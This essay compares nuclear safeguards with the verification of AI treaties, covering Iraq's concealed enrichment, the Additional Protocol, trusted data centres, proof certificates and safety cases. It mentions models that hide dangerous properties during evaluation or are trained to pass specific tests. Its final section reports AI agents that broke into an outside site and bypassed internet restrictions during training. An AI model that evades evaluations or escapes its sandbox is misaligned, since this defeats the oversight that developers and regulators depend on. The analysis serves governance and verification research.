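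The discs were calutron magnets, and in June a second team went looking for them. Guards kept the inspectors out of one military camp for three days, and it was empty when they got in. The team arrived at the next camp without warning. While guards refused the team entry, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw about 100 trucks leaving by a rear exit. Other inspectors drove around the camp and photographed the convoy, and Iraqi security men shot at them. In July, Iraq declared three enrichment methods and nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported. In September, another team seized documents on bomb design from buildings in central Baghdad.

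Only eight of the 70 separators planned for Tarmiya's main building were running when the war began. Davis and Kay estimate that at full design output the plant would have produced 15–30 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs.

The inspectors who visited Iraq before the war had followed their rules. Routine inspections under the 1972 model agreement cover agreed points in declared facilities, so inspectors checking a reactor at Tuwaitha had no right to look inside the building next door. The IAEA could have asked for a special inspection, but as Carlson and colleagues point out, it had no information about a specific location to justify one. According to Davis and Kay, no member of the NPT had offered such information about Iraq, and the IAEA's directors had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies. More access would have helped only if the inspectors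 had also known where to look.

The checks on declared material did limit what Iraq could do. It secretly separated only about 6 g of plutonium, far less than the 8 kg that counts as a significant quantity, although half of the 6 g came from fuel that the IAEA had agreed to exempt from safeguards. Iraq also began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its reactor fuel and turn it into metal by April 1991, but the air raids stopped it in January. The IAEA later called this plan "a blatant and readily detectable violation", which is probably right, but inspectors visited only twice a year and might have detected it several months too late.

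### The Additional Protocol

After Iraq, the IAEA looked for ways to check that a state's declarations were complete as well as accurate. It could use some of them without new legal powers, including unannounced inspections and environmental sampling at declared plants. Inspectors take environmental samples by wiping surfaces with cloths, and a laboratory examines the particles for signs of undeclared work, such as uranium enriched further than the operator declared. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997) records that by June 1997 inspectors had taken samples for later comparison at eight enrichment plants and 39 hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material.

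Other measures required states to accept new obligations. Delegates from 61 states negotiated these measures between July 1996 and April 1997, and the IAEA's Board approved the result, the Model Additional Protocol, in May 1997. A state can choose to adopt it in addition to its existing safeguards agreement.

Besides declaring its nuclear material, a state under the Protocol describes the buildings on its nuclear sites, its uranium mines, its research on the fuel cycle even if no nuclear material is involved, and its manufacture and export of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit places beyond the declared facilities and take environmental samples there. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting a nuclear site and want to see another building on it.

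Under these rules, Iraq would have had to describe the other buildings at Tuwaitha, and an inspector at the reactor could have asked to see the calutron laboratory the same day. At Tarmiya, 24 hours' notice would have given Iraq time to remove a lot of equipment. According to Davis and Kay, Iraq used deception or refused entry during the 1991 inspections whenever it had at least six hours' notice. Environmental sampling partly makes up for the delay, because removing every particle from a building is much harder than removing the machines.

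Giving inspectors more access could expose secrets, and many governments wanted strict confidentiality rules. The Protocol therefore allows managed access, in which a state arranges an inspection so that inspectors can check compliance without seeing unrelated secrets. For example, a factory operator might cover a machine and let inspectors take samples from the floor around it. If the samples show no trace of uranium, the inspectors have the information they need without finding out how the machine works.

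The United States went further. Its Protocol is almost identical to the model but excludes inspectors from activities with direct national security significance, according to a US rule reproduced by GlobalSpec. The NPT already allows the United States to have nuclear weapons, so the exclusion does little harm to safeguards. In an AI agreement, a similar exclusion would exempt military models from inspection, as would the military exemption in the 1972 text.

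In June 2026 Japan told the IAEA's Board that 140 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. A year earlier, the IAEA had counted six other states with a Protocol, the five nuclear-weapon states and India, which would bring the total to 146 if those six are unchanged. States can still refuse a Protocol, and some with nuclear industries have. In 2020 Carlson and colleagues counted 63 states with comprehensive agreements and nuclear facilities. Of these, 54 had a Protocol in force and five had not yet negotiated one.

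Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that comprehensive agreements alone repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, but that agreements combined with the Protocol have had no known major failure. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. Few states are known to have attempted a serious violation under the stronger system, and the world learned the extent of Iraq's programme only after Iraq had lost a war.

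### The evidence an AI inspector would need

Inspectors need to see far more of a developer's work to check a safety certificate than to count chips. A proof about a neural network normally applies to one exact set of weights. To check it, somebody has to rerun the proof with those weights and confirm that the deployed model uses them. A safety case depends on a wider range of evidence, nearly all of it sensitive.

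| Evidence | What it could help establish | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | That the proof or tests apply to the deployed model | The model itself |
| Training records | How the developer made the model, and whether it trained the model on the test questions | Data and methods that competitors want |
| Test results, including full transcripts | Whether the reported failure rate is accurate | Attacks that still work |
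| Logs from use | Whether people use the model within the limits that the safety case assumes | Users' private information |
| Interviews with staff | Failures that the developer left out | Unrelated projects and technical knowledge |

Training records, for example, matter because a developer could train a model to refuse the particular questions in a safety test. The model would pass the test but still answer similar questions the evaluators had not thought of. An inspector who saw only the final score could not detect this.

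Nuclear inspectors also handle secrets, but they can usually separate the secret from the thing they are checking. An inspector who measures a container of plutonium learns its mass, which does not help anyone build a bomb. The inspector also cannot take the plutonium unnoticed. With an AI model, the weights are both the object of the inspection and the developer's most valuable secret. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A thief could copy that onto a portable drive, or send it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours, and the developer might never notice.

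The choice of inspectors makes this harder. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. In bilateral agreements, the two states inspected each other 95% of the time. If the United States and China followed this precedent in an AI agreement, they would inspect each other's models. Multilateral agreements used an international organisation's inspectors about ten times as often as bilateral ones did, and states would find it more acceptable to entrust secrets to such an organisation than to each other.

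International inspectors would still pose a risk to companies' secrets. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the IAEA and the chemical weapons organisation earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000–3 million. They discuss this gap as a problem for recruiting and keeping staff, but it also affects secrecy, because an inspector who has spent a year reading one company's training records would be very attractive to its competitors.

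Choosing inspectors creates a similar dilemma. The teams in Iraq needed people who understood bomb design and enrichment, so the IAEA or the UN commission asked the five nuclear-weapon states to nominate them. Most of the people best able to judge a safety case for an advanced model work or have worked for the companies that build such models. Excluding them would protect secrets but weaken the inspections.

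### Access that reassures and exposes

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have used this kind of conflict to explain why arms control is so rare. A state needs to see enough of its rival's activities to know whether the rival is complying, but that access may also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. If the inspected state limits access to protect itself, its rival cannot be confident that it isn't cheating. The problem is worst where satellites and spies are not enough and inspectors have to enter places where permitted and prohibited work happen side by side. Sometimes no level of access is enough to reassure one state and still safe for the other, so they may fail to agree even if both would prefer a limit on arms.

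In August 2026, an article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on military strategy, extended the argument to AI. It considers an agreement between the United States and China that requires each to declare large training runs in advance and allow monitoring of them. To check that a run stays below a threshold, monitors might ask about the number of chips, how they are connected, how busy they are and what program they are running. From the answers, they could learn how quickly the other state can put computing power to use, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do national security work.

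The article's main argument is that solving one part of the problem can make another part worse. Suppose a state gives monitors only summary reports on its use of chips. A rival with good AI tools could combine the reports with satellite images, electricity data, job advertisements and research papers to work out when a laboratory is preparing a new model. As those tools improve, the same reports reveal more, so the state has to consider what its rival could infer from stored data in ten years as well as today. If the state responds by releasing less, its rival has less assurance, and the rival's domestic opponents of the agreement can use the uncertainty to demand still more access.

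The article recommends that monitoring be "filterable". It would have to separate the answer about compliance from all other information and let the inspected state check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. Managed access already does this with covers and agreed samples. The article says it is conjecture that this would work for AI against a hostile state.

Its example is less demanding than a verified-AI requirement, because monitors only have to find out whether a state is training a large model. Checking a safety case also requires judging how the model behaves, which calls for access to the model or to detailed test results. But a state may lose less by disclosing some facts about safety than by disclosing its computing capacity. If a treaty asked only whether a model gives instructions for making nerve agents, a truthful "no" would reveal very little about the laboratory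 that built it.

Baker (2023) is more optimistic, provided that researchers develop ways to inspect chips without exposing the data on them, because states have accepted intrusive checks before. Nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But a missile base is still useful after a rival learns where it is, partly because knowing the location does not let the rival copy the missiles. The precedents are therefore most helpful for disclosing the locations of data centres and much less helpful for opening the models inside.

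### The jointly trusted data centre

A more ambitious answer is to build a place where the parties can run checks without showing each other their secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford University report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes putting special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and setting up a separate data centre, verified by all the parties, for checking confidential material.

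For a safety case, a check might work as follows:

1. The monitoring hardware in the developer's data centre records a cryptographic fingerprint of the deployed model. This is a short code calculated from the weights, and even a tiny change to the weights would produce a different code.
2. The developer sends the weights to the jointly trusted data centre in encrypted form.
3. Computers there confirm that the weights match the fingerprint, so the developer cannot submit a safer model than the one it uses.
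4. A program that both sides have examined runs the agreed tests.
5. The data centre releases the result, deletes the weights and keeps a record that the test took place.

Inspectors would learn whether the deployed model had passed, but they would not see its weights. If the program runs 10,000 tests and reports only whether the model passed each one, the results that leave the building contain at most 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes. One terabyte of model weights is 800 million times as large.

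However, small amounts of information can be dangerous. A prompt that gets around a model's safeguards may be only a few sentences long, and an inspector who wrote the prompt and sees that the model failed that test has a working attack. The data centre could release only the total number of failures, but then nobody outside could check how serious they were or whether they had a common cause. The developer would probably want the details to fix the model, and it could receive them separately.

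Under this arrangement, inspectors can also check only for things they thought of in advance. The first team in Iraq had no test for calutrons. Its members noticed too many electrical cabinets at Tarmiya, and later inspectors found the calutrons' magnets by climbing a water tower. Inspectors who can run only agreed programs on submitted files are limited in the same way as nuclear inspectors who could visit only agreed points in declared facilities. An AI agreement would therefore also need an equivalent of the Additional Protocol, such as a right to add new tests at short notice, interview staff and investigate undeclared models.

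Harack and colleagues make deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They suppose that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms will improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover that work too. On these assumptions, they judge that states could not verify rules on data centre computation in 2025 but could after five years of serious effort. They expect only limited success in verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons, even after the same effort. A model certified in a data centre could end up in a drone, where inspectors would probably lose track of it.

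### Trusting the equipment

The scheme requires countries to trust the hardware instead of the inspectors. If one country designs the monitoring device, the other will suspect a back door. Aarne and Petrie study this problem in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (2025) for a security processor that would sit beside an AI chip and confirm what the chip had done. They doubt that ordinary commercial security designs would be adequate, because manufacturers rush to release new chips and usually plan for less determined attackers than a hostile government. They also note a long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

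One proposed remedy is for rival countries to design the device together and justify every choice to each other. Hiding a weakness would then be harder, because its designer would have to give a convincing reason for it. If the countries cannot cooperate that closely, each could build its own security processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would shut down if their outputs differed, so a back door in one would be useless without a matching one in the other.

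The processors would still need a tamper-resistant case, and Aarne and Petrie consider physical protection harder to verify than software or chip designs. They suggest nested cases from different countries. Each country could also make the case that protects its rival's chips, which would give it a strong reason to make one that the rival cannot open. The extra cost might be acceptable, since in their illustration duplication raises the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

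The IAEA faces a milder version of this problem. Its inspectors use cameras and seals at the inspected state's plants, and that state has an interest in defeating them. But if the inspectors suspect tampering, they can measure the plutonium again, whereas AI inspectors could not measure past computation again.

### Progress by late 2026

By late 2026, there are mostly designs and components, with little evidence that anyone has combined them into a system that rival states would trust. Aarne and Petrie name three open-source projects that could supply parts. OpenTitan and Caliptra produce designs for security hardware, and seL4 is a small operating-system core whose correctness researchers have proved mathematically. None of these would verify an AI treaty by itself. The gateway proposed in 2026 to record a cluster's network traffic is still a schematic design, and in August War on the Rocks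 still treated reliable filtering against a hostile state as unproven. The five-year estimate from Oxford also assumes serious effort, so a system may not be ready by 2030 if governments do too little.

Baker (2023) recommends starting with a limited system that could expand quickly if governments decided they needed it, because the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA took a similar approach to remote monitoring, running trials in 1996 and 1997 at a fuel store in Switzerland and a store of highly enriched uranium in the United States before the system's planned introduction in 1998. Governments could test a jointly trusted data centre at even lower risk by using a model whose weights are already public. Engineers from both sides could try to smuggle in a different model, falsify a result or extract the weights, and neither country would lose a secret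 if they succeeded.

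## Proof certificates as treaty evidence

Of all the evidence a developer could give an inspector, a mathematical proof requires the least trust in the developer. The developer supplies the model with a proof certificate, which is a proof that a simple program can check. The inspector runs that program and doesn't need to know how the developer found the proof or whether the developer is honest. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a general approach to AI safety that relies on such certificates. It also argues that certificates would help parties with little trust in each other to cooperate, and cites nuclear treaties as a precedent.

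### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal starts from the limits of testing. Testers can show that a model does something dangerous, but not that it never will. ChatGPT went through several months of evaluation, and users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. More testing would not always help, because a model that hides a dangerous property during an evaluation leaves the same record as a model that never had it (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*).

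Under the guaranteed safe AI framework, a developer whose system exceeds a risk or capability threshold has to provide a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee depends on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. For a self-driving car, the world model would describe roads, weather and other drivers, and the specification might set a maximum probability of a collision. The verifier produces the guarantee that the car's system meets the specification in the modeled world.

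Besides absolute proof, the framework allows a guarantee to be a reliable upper limit on the probability that the system violates the specification or, in harder cases, an estimate that approaches such a limit as the verifier uses more computing power. The estimate would be awkward in a treaty because an inspector has to decide on a particular day and may not know how far the estimate is from the limit.

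Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Informal testing is at level 1, and automated attempts to provoke failures are at levels 4 and 5. They think strong guarantees need level 8 or higher, where the verifier can at least calculate how much it has left to cover. At level 10, people can read and check the whole proof. They rank world models on a similar scale. Near the bottom is a trained simulator that nobody can look inside, and further up are models that experts have audited or derived from the laws of physics. At the top there is no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world.

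### A proof about a two-input network

A very small example shows how a certificate works. Take a network with inputs x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and the output

y = max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x1)

The function max(0, z) leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Many real neural networks consist largely of additions, multiplications and this function. Suppose the safety specification requires y never to exceed 1.5.

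The quickest method is to work out the range of each part. Since x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, the first term lies between 0 and 1. The second term has the same range, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too high to prove the specification, because the method allows both terms to equal 1 at once, when one of them is always zero.

The prover, meaning the program that looks for a proof, can do better by splitting the inputs into two cases:

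| Case | First term | Second term | Output | Facts that limit the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 ≥ x2 | x1 − x2 | 0 | x1 − x2 | x1 ≤ 1 and −x2 ≤ 0 |
| x1 < x2 | 0 | x2 − x1 | x2 − x1 | x2 ≤ 1 and −x1 ≤ 0 |

In each row, adding the two facts in the last column gives an output of at most 1, which is below 1.5.

This table is a complete certificate. A checker confirms that the two cases cover every possible input, that the terms simplify as shown, and that the facts add up to the claimed limit. These checks take only simple arithmetic and comparisons, and the checker doesn't have to work out which cases to use.

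Now suppose a dishonest developer claims that y never exceeds 0.9. The claim is false, because y is 1 when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, so any certificate for it must contain a mistake. If the developer leaves out the first case, the cases no longer cover every input, and if the developer includes it, the listed facts cannot add up to 0.9. The checker rejects the certificate either way, so it makes no difference whether the prover was a rival state's laboratory or an unreliable AI system. The checker will also reject a botched proof of a true claim, but the developer can then try again.

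Showing that a specification fails is easier than showing that it holds, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) also notes. Anyone can refute the limit of 0.9 by running the network once on the input (1, 0), but a proof of the limit of 1 has to cover infinitely many inputs.

The computation required grows with the number of cases, which can double with each max(0, z) whose input could be either positive or negative. The example has two such terms, which give four combinations, but two of these never matter because x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 have opposite signs. A network with 30 undecided terms can have about a billion cases, and one with 100 can have about 10^30. A computer that handled a billion cases a second would need roughly 40 trillion years to go through the larger number. The checker doesn't have to search for a proof, but it still has to go through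 every case in the certificate.

Restricting the inputs makes the problem much easier. If x1 lies between 0.6 and 0.8 and x2 between 0.1 and 0.3, then x1 − x2 is always positive, so no split is needed and the range method shows that y lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Researchers therefore often prove that small changes to a known input have little effect. An inspector learns nothing from such a proof about inputs outside the range.

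Real verification programs are large and complicated. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), proving a mature verifier free of mistakes would be close to infeasible, so researchers instead make it output a proof and check that. This works only if the checker is much simpler than the verifier and provides strong guarantees itself. Desmartin and colleagues wrote the first such checker that has itself been proved correct, for proofs from Marabou, a neural network verifier. *TorchLean* (2026) takes the same approach in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. When it needs the tightest possible limits, it checks certificates exported by untrusted outside verifiers.

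Certificates for probabilistic claims are less advanced. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* reports that newer verifiers with probabilistic guarantees lack proof certificates, and that checking their results will require formal libraries of probability theory. This gap matters for a treaty because most realistic world models involve chance.

### What an inspector would have to check

Dalrymple and colleagues say that a proof checker can be a few hundred lines of code, so each party to an agreement could write its own and compare results. Checking a proof requires the model's exact weights, which would have to be kept secret, for example in a data centre that all parties trust.

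Computers round numbers, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not quite describe what the chip does. The organisers of a 2025 competition for verification programs found that the same input could break a specification on one machine and meet it on another because the machines rounded differently. An agreement could require a safety margin, for example by having developers prove a limit of 1.4 when the treaty requires 1.5.

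The inspectors then have to read what the proof claims, which no proof checker can do for them. If an agreement includes the specification as a formula, they only need to confirm that the certificate contains the same formula, but diplomats would first have to agree on the mathematics. If an agreement instead forbids models that "help anyone make nerve agents", somebody has to judge whether the developer's formula means the same thing. Nora Ammann runs the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. In *Safeguarded AI*, she expects that as computers do more of the proving, what people still have to trust will be the specifications and their assumptions.

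A developer could also cheat through the assumptions. Suppose the certificate for the two-input network assumes that x1 is greater than 2, which is not true of any permitted input. Every claim about the permitted inputs that meet this assumption is then true, including the claim that y is never more than −5. The checker would accept the proof, and an inspector who looked only at the checker's result would learn nothing about the network. Inspectors therefore have to confirm that the assumptions describe situations that really occur.

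Even a world model built in good faith can weaken a guarantee considerably, because small errors add up over many steps. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if a correct proof covers *n* steps and the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, the system will meet the specification in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error of 0.1% per step, the guarantee is about 90% over 100 steps and only 37% over 1,000.

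Finally, the inspectors have to confirm that the running model is the certified one. Ammann lists this among the open problems, because someone who did not produce a proof needs a good reason to believe that it concerns the system in front of them and not another one. One way to do this is to write a cryptographic fingerprint of the model into the certificate and have trusted hardware report the fingerprint of the model in use:

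1. The inspector sends the data centre a new random number.
2. A security processor beside the AI chip calculates the fingerprint of the loaded model.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint and the random number with a secret key that never leaves it.
4. The inspector checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one in the certificate.

The random number prevents the operator from recording a genuine answer and resending it after changing the model. ARIA commissioned Aarne and Petrie to study such a processor. They want to use it to make verifiable claims about a chip's future behaviour as well as its past behaviour. If that works, the chip could refuse to run a model that has no valid certificate.

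The fingerprint has to cover the program as well as the weights. If somebody changes the program so that it adds up the terms of the small network twice, y can reach 2 even though the weights are the same. Developers often store weights less precisely to make a model cheaper to run. This changes the fingerprint, as it should, because the proof may no longer hold. The scheme covers only chips with the trusted processor. If someone copies the weights to ordinary chips elsewhere, the fingerprint reports will not show it.

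### Networks that verifiers could handle in 2025

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report the results of a yearly competition between verification programs. Seven programs attempted problems from 25 sets, usually with a time limit of seconds or minutes per problem. The problems give a fair idea of what the field considers difficult but worth attempting:

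| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | The drone remains stable in a given region |
| Filter for questions to a chatbot | About 4,000 | Reworded versions of a sentence get the right label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | About 13,000 | Ten rules about which turn to advise |
| Image classifiers based on transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes in brightness do not change the label |
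| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changes to chosen pixels do not change the label |

The transformers in the competition are tiny compared with those behind large language models. Their designers cut them down to two or three layers because the full design is hard to verify, and the models label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. A trillion-parameter model would have about 7,000 times as many parameters as VGG-16.

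The difficulty depends on the number of inputs as well as the number of parameters. Some of the networks with tens of millions of parameters have only two or five inputs, so a verifier can divide the input space into small boxes and check each one separately. With two inputs, cutting each range into 100 pieces gives 10,000 boxes. With the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image, halving each range gives 2^3072 boxes. The problem is even harder for language models, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^47 prompts of ten words, and a useful model has to accept much longer ones.

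The properties are narrow too. In the chatbot problem, the system must recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, because European law requires an honest answer. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network then labels the list. The verifier proves that the small network gives the right label everywhere in a box around the rewordings that the researchers generated. The proof does not cover the language model, and a user may choose a wording outside the box.

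The results also show why a certificate is better than a verifier's answer alone. Three of the seven programs at least once gave a wrong answer or claimed that a property failed without supplying a valid example. One of them did so 55 times, though it relies on sampling and its author describes its proofs as unsound. When two programs disagreed, the organisers accepted that a property failed only if rerunning the supplied input confirmed it. They could not similarly check an answer that a property held, unless another program refuted it or they had built the problem to have a known answer. An inspectorate that accepted such answers without certificates would be relying on software that sometimes makes mistakes.

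The organisers scheduled another competition for July 2026, according to *VNN-COMP's International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*, so the state of the art has probably advanced somewhat, though a breakthrough for large language models seems unlikely so far. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, which appeared in October 2026, still describes the need for formal guarantees as unmet. It proposes matching types of transformer with simpler models of computation whose limits mathematicians already understand. This could eventually show what a given design can never do, but it is far from providing a certificate for a particular chatbot.

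### AI-written proofs and ARIA's change of plan

AI systems that write proofs change the amount of work verification takes more than they change its logic. Proofs about ordinary software used to take experts a great deal of work, and the effort grew quickly with the size of the program. The results could still be worth the effort. In HACMS, an American military research programme, verified components such as the seL4 operating-system core withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. If AI can write such proofs with little human effort, many more systems could have them. The AI need not be trustworthy, because the checker will reject a bad proof whoever wrote it.

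ARIA is pursuing proof-based checking. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, who then ran the Safeguarded AI programme, said that a proof checker is harder for an AI to cheat than ordinary software tests. A program can pass a fixed set of tests without being correct, but a proof has to cover every case. Ammann gives the example of a model that, by itself, rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a task that would have taken engineers between 2 and 17 weeks. This example involved programming, not proof, so it shows how much software will need checking rather than how well AI can check it.

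For neural networks, AI can search for certificates that avoid going through every case. Engineers often prove that a machine is stable by finding a quantity that always falls as the machine moves, as energy does in a pendulum slowed by friction. Finding such a quantity for a complicated system is hard, but checking one is much easier. Researchers now train small neural networks to compute this quantity. The 2025 competition included examples for nine control tasks, with networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and systems described by two to six numbers, far fewer than a power grid would need.

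AI might also write ordinary software that replaces a neural network and comes with a proof. This would suit a treaty very well where it works, but nobody knows how to write an ordinary program that does what a large language model does.

ARIA's plans have moved away from anything like a treaty. Its £59 million programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verified "gatekeepers", which is close to a verified-AI requirement.

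In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme meant to develop specialised AI for this work, because it expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills. It moved £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and chose cybersecurity instead. By May 2026 Ammann thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely, and the programme turned to making society more resilient. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight cybersecurity projects, including work to contain AI agents and to protect the code on millions of Android devices.

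The change shows that ARIA, a government agency with a budget for this purpose, no longer expects a gatekeeper agreement soon enough to plan around it. It does not show that the mathematics failed, since ARIA still wants verified software and is spending more on the tools. ARIA's other reason is more worrying for a treaty. The physical-systems projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way to give people access to powerful AI than a general chat service. ARIA had hypothesized that high-risk AI might not be made openly available, but it concluded that this had proved false.

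### Objections and the gatekeeper reply

One objection to guaranteed safe AI is that the world is too complicated to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. They also point out that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reply, especially for a treaty, because the parties can argue about an assumption that is written down and might otherwise not notice it until it fails.

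They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing because it shows only that something, perhaps a huge neural network, can predict the world well, and inspectors need a model that people can understand. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both understandable and highly accurate.

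Their solution is to allow for every behaviour within some set instead of predicting which one will occur. For example, a proof about a self-driving car could assume only that a pedestrian moves no faster than a person can run, and show that the car never hits anyone under that assumption. For a chatbot, the same method would rule out almost every answer, because if the proof assumes that users may do anything they like with an answer, even a school chemistry lesson could lead to harm.

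Harm is also hard to define. People disagree about borderline cases, and whether advice harms someone depends on many facts about that person. Developers could use a measurable substitute, such as a list of forbidden chemicals, but a capable system may find ways to satisfy it and still do damage. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle in economics that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it.

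Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most other approaches also need a formal account of what an AI system should do. That is true of training, where developers have to choose something to optimise, but less true of assessment, because an experienced reviewer can recognise a harmful answer without a definition of harm. Some of the properties governments now ask about are even harder to define. Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, frameworks and other governance instruments, and found that such rules increasingly call for evidence of properties such as the absence of hidden objectives. Proving that a model has no hidden objectives would first require a mathematical definition of a hidden objective. Until there is one, regulators would need a safety case.

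Starting with narrow specifications is more practical. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. Governments could agree on a list of pathogens far more easily than on a definition of harm.

Current verifiers cannot handle large networks, but the developer may not have to prove anything about them. In the framework, the AI system cannot act on the world directly, and every output must first pass a check by a small program called a gatekeeper. In an insulin pump, for instance, a huge neural network could suggest the dose, and a few lines of verified code could cap any suggestion at the limit. The proof then concerns only those few lines, so it holds even if the network behaves strangely, and the developer could replace the network without proving the limit again.

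Gatekeepers work best when outputs are simple and a precise rule can identify the acceptable ones, as with a dose or a DNA sequence. For ordinary text, the gatekeeper would have to assess what a sentence means and what someone might do with it. That usually takes another neural network, which would also have to be verified.

A gatekeeper also protects people only if no one can bypass it. An insulin pump has one motor, so engineers can put the check just in front of it. But anyone who obtains a copy of a language model's file can run it without the gatekeeper, so inspectors would also have to look for copies.

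### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Dalrymple and colleagues write that several nuclear treaties succeeded partly because each party could verify that the others were not turning their nuclear activities to military purposes. The history only partly supports this. The committee that wrote the model safeguards agreement did most of its work after the NPT had entered into force. Existing IAEA inspections gave governments some idea of what they were agreeing to, but they made their commitments before they knew exactly how the IAEA would check compliance.

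Checking a proof requires less trust than a nuclear inspection. At a reprocessing plant, the IAEA has to send people, install cameras and accept a measurement error that can exceed the amount of plutonium in several bombs. A proof checker has no comparable error. If Chinese and American officials run separate checkers on the same certificate, they should get the same answer, and either side can examine the other's few hundred lines of code. No government can repeat the IAEA's measurements at home in this way.

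However, the certificate removes the need for trust only on the point it proves. In a dispute, the parties would probably argue about the specification, the world model or the fingerprint, and a correct proof would settle none of these. Nor would it reveal undeclared models, just as inspections of Iraq's declared material before 1991 did not reveal its enrichment work.

Proofs may be most useful to inspectors, at least at first, for their own equipment. A monitoring device in a rival's data centre has a fixed and fairly simple job, so it suits a proof much better than a chatbot does. The proof would not cover the device's physical casing, which is harder to verify. If both states could verify the software in a device that neither fully trusts the other to build, they would remove one obstacle to inspecting anything else.

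## Safety cases as treaty evidence

Formal proof methods do not yet work on large language models, so a developer who needed permission to deploy one would have to rely mostly on a safety case. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), and people in car making, health care and high-rise building safety now write them too. Nuclear operators submit them to their national regulator, not to the IAEA. Under an AI treaty that relied on safety cases, rival governments would therefore have to trust a kind of document that has mostly passed between companies and their own regulators.

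### How a safety case fits together

A safety case divides a top claim into sub-claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, such as test results or a network diagram. It also needs an argument for why the sub-claims together establish the top claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an argument as the rule that links what people know or assume to the claim they are examining. The argument is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for going straight from the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack to the evidence, without arguing that the evidence is enough.

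Suppose a developer wants to show that a model cannot act outside its test environment while evaluators ask it to break into practice computers. A very short safety case might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| No connection leads out of the test cluster | Network diagram, scans from inside the cluster | The diagram shows every device and shared service |
| The model cannot break through the barriers | Six weeks of failed attacks by security experts and other AI models | The attackers were at least as skilled as the model |
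| Nobody carries the model's work out | Staff rules, a record of every file that leaves | Staff follow the rules and the record is complete |

The argument is that the model can escape only through an existing connection, one it forces open, or a person. If there is another route, the top claim could be false even if all the evidence is sound. A monitor that halts an escape in progress would be useful, but it would not support the claim that the model cannot escape. The developer would have to make the weaker claim that somebody would stop the model before it did harm.

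The example is invented, but the measures resemble those in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI trains models in sandboxes (closed-off software environments) and uses network barriers to cut the whole cluster off from the internet. It also has teams of its strongest models look for ways out.

OpenAI had good reason to tighten these measures. In July 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In September another agent found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The first sub-claim of the example safety case would have been false for that training run.

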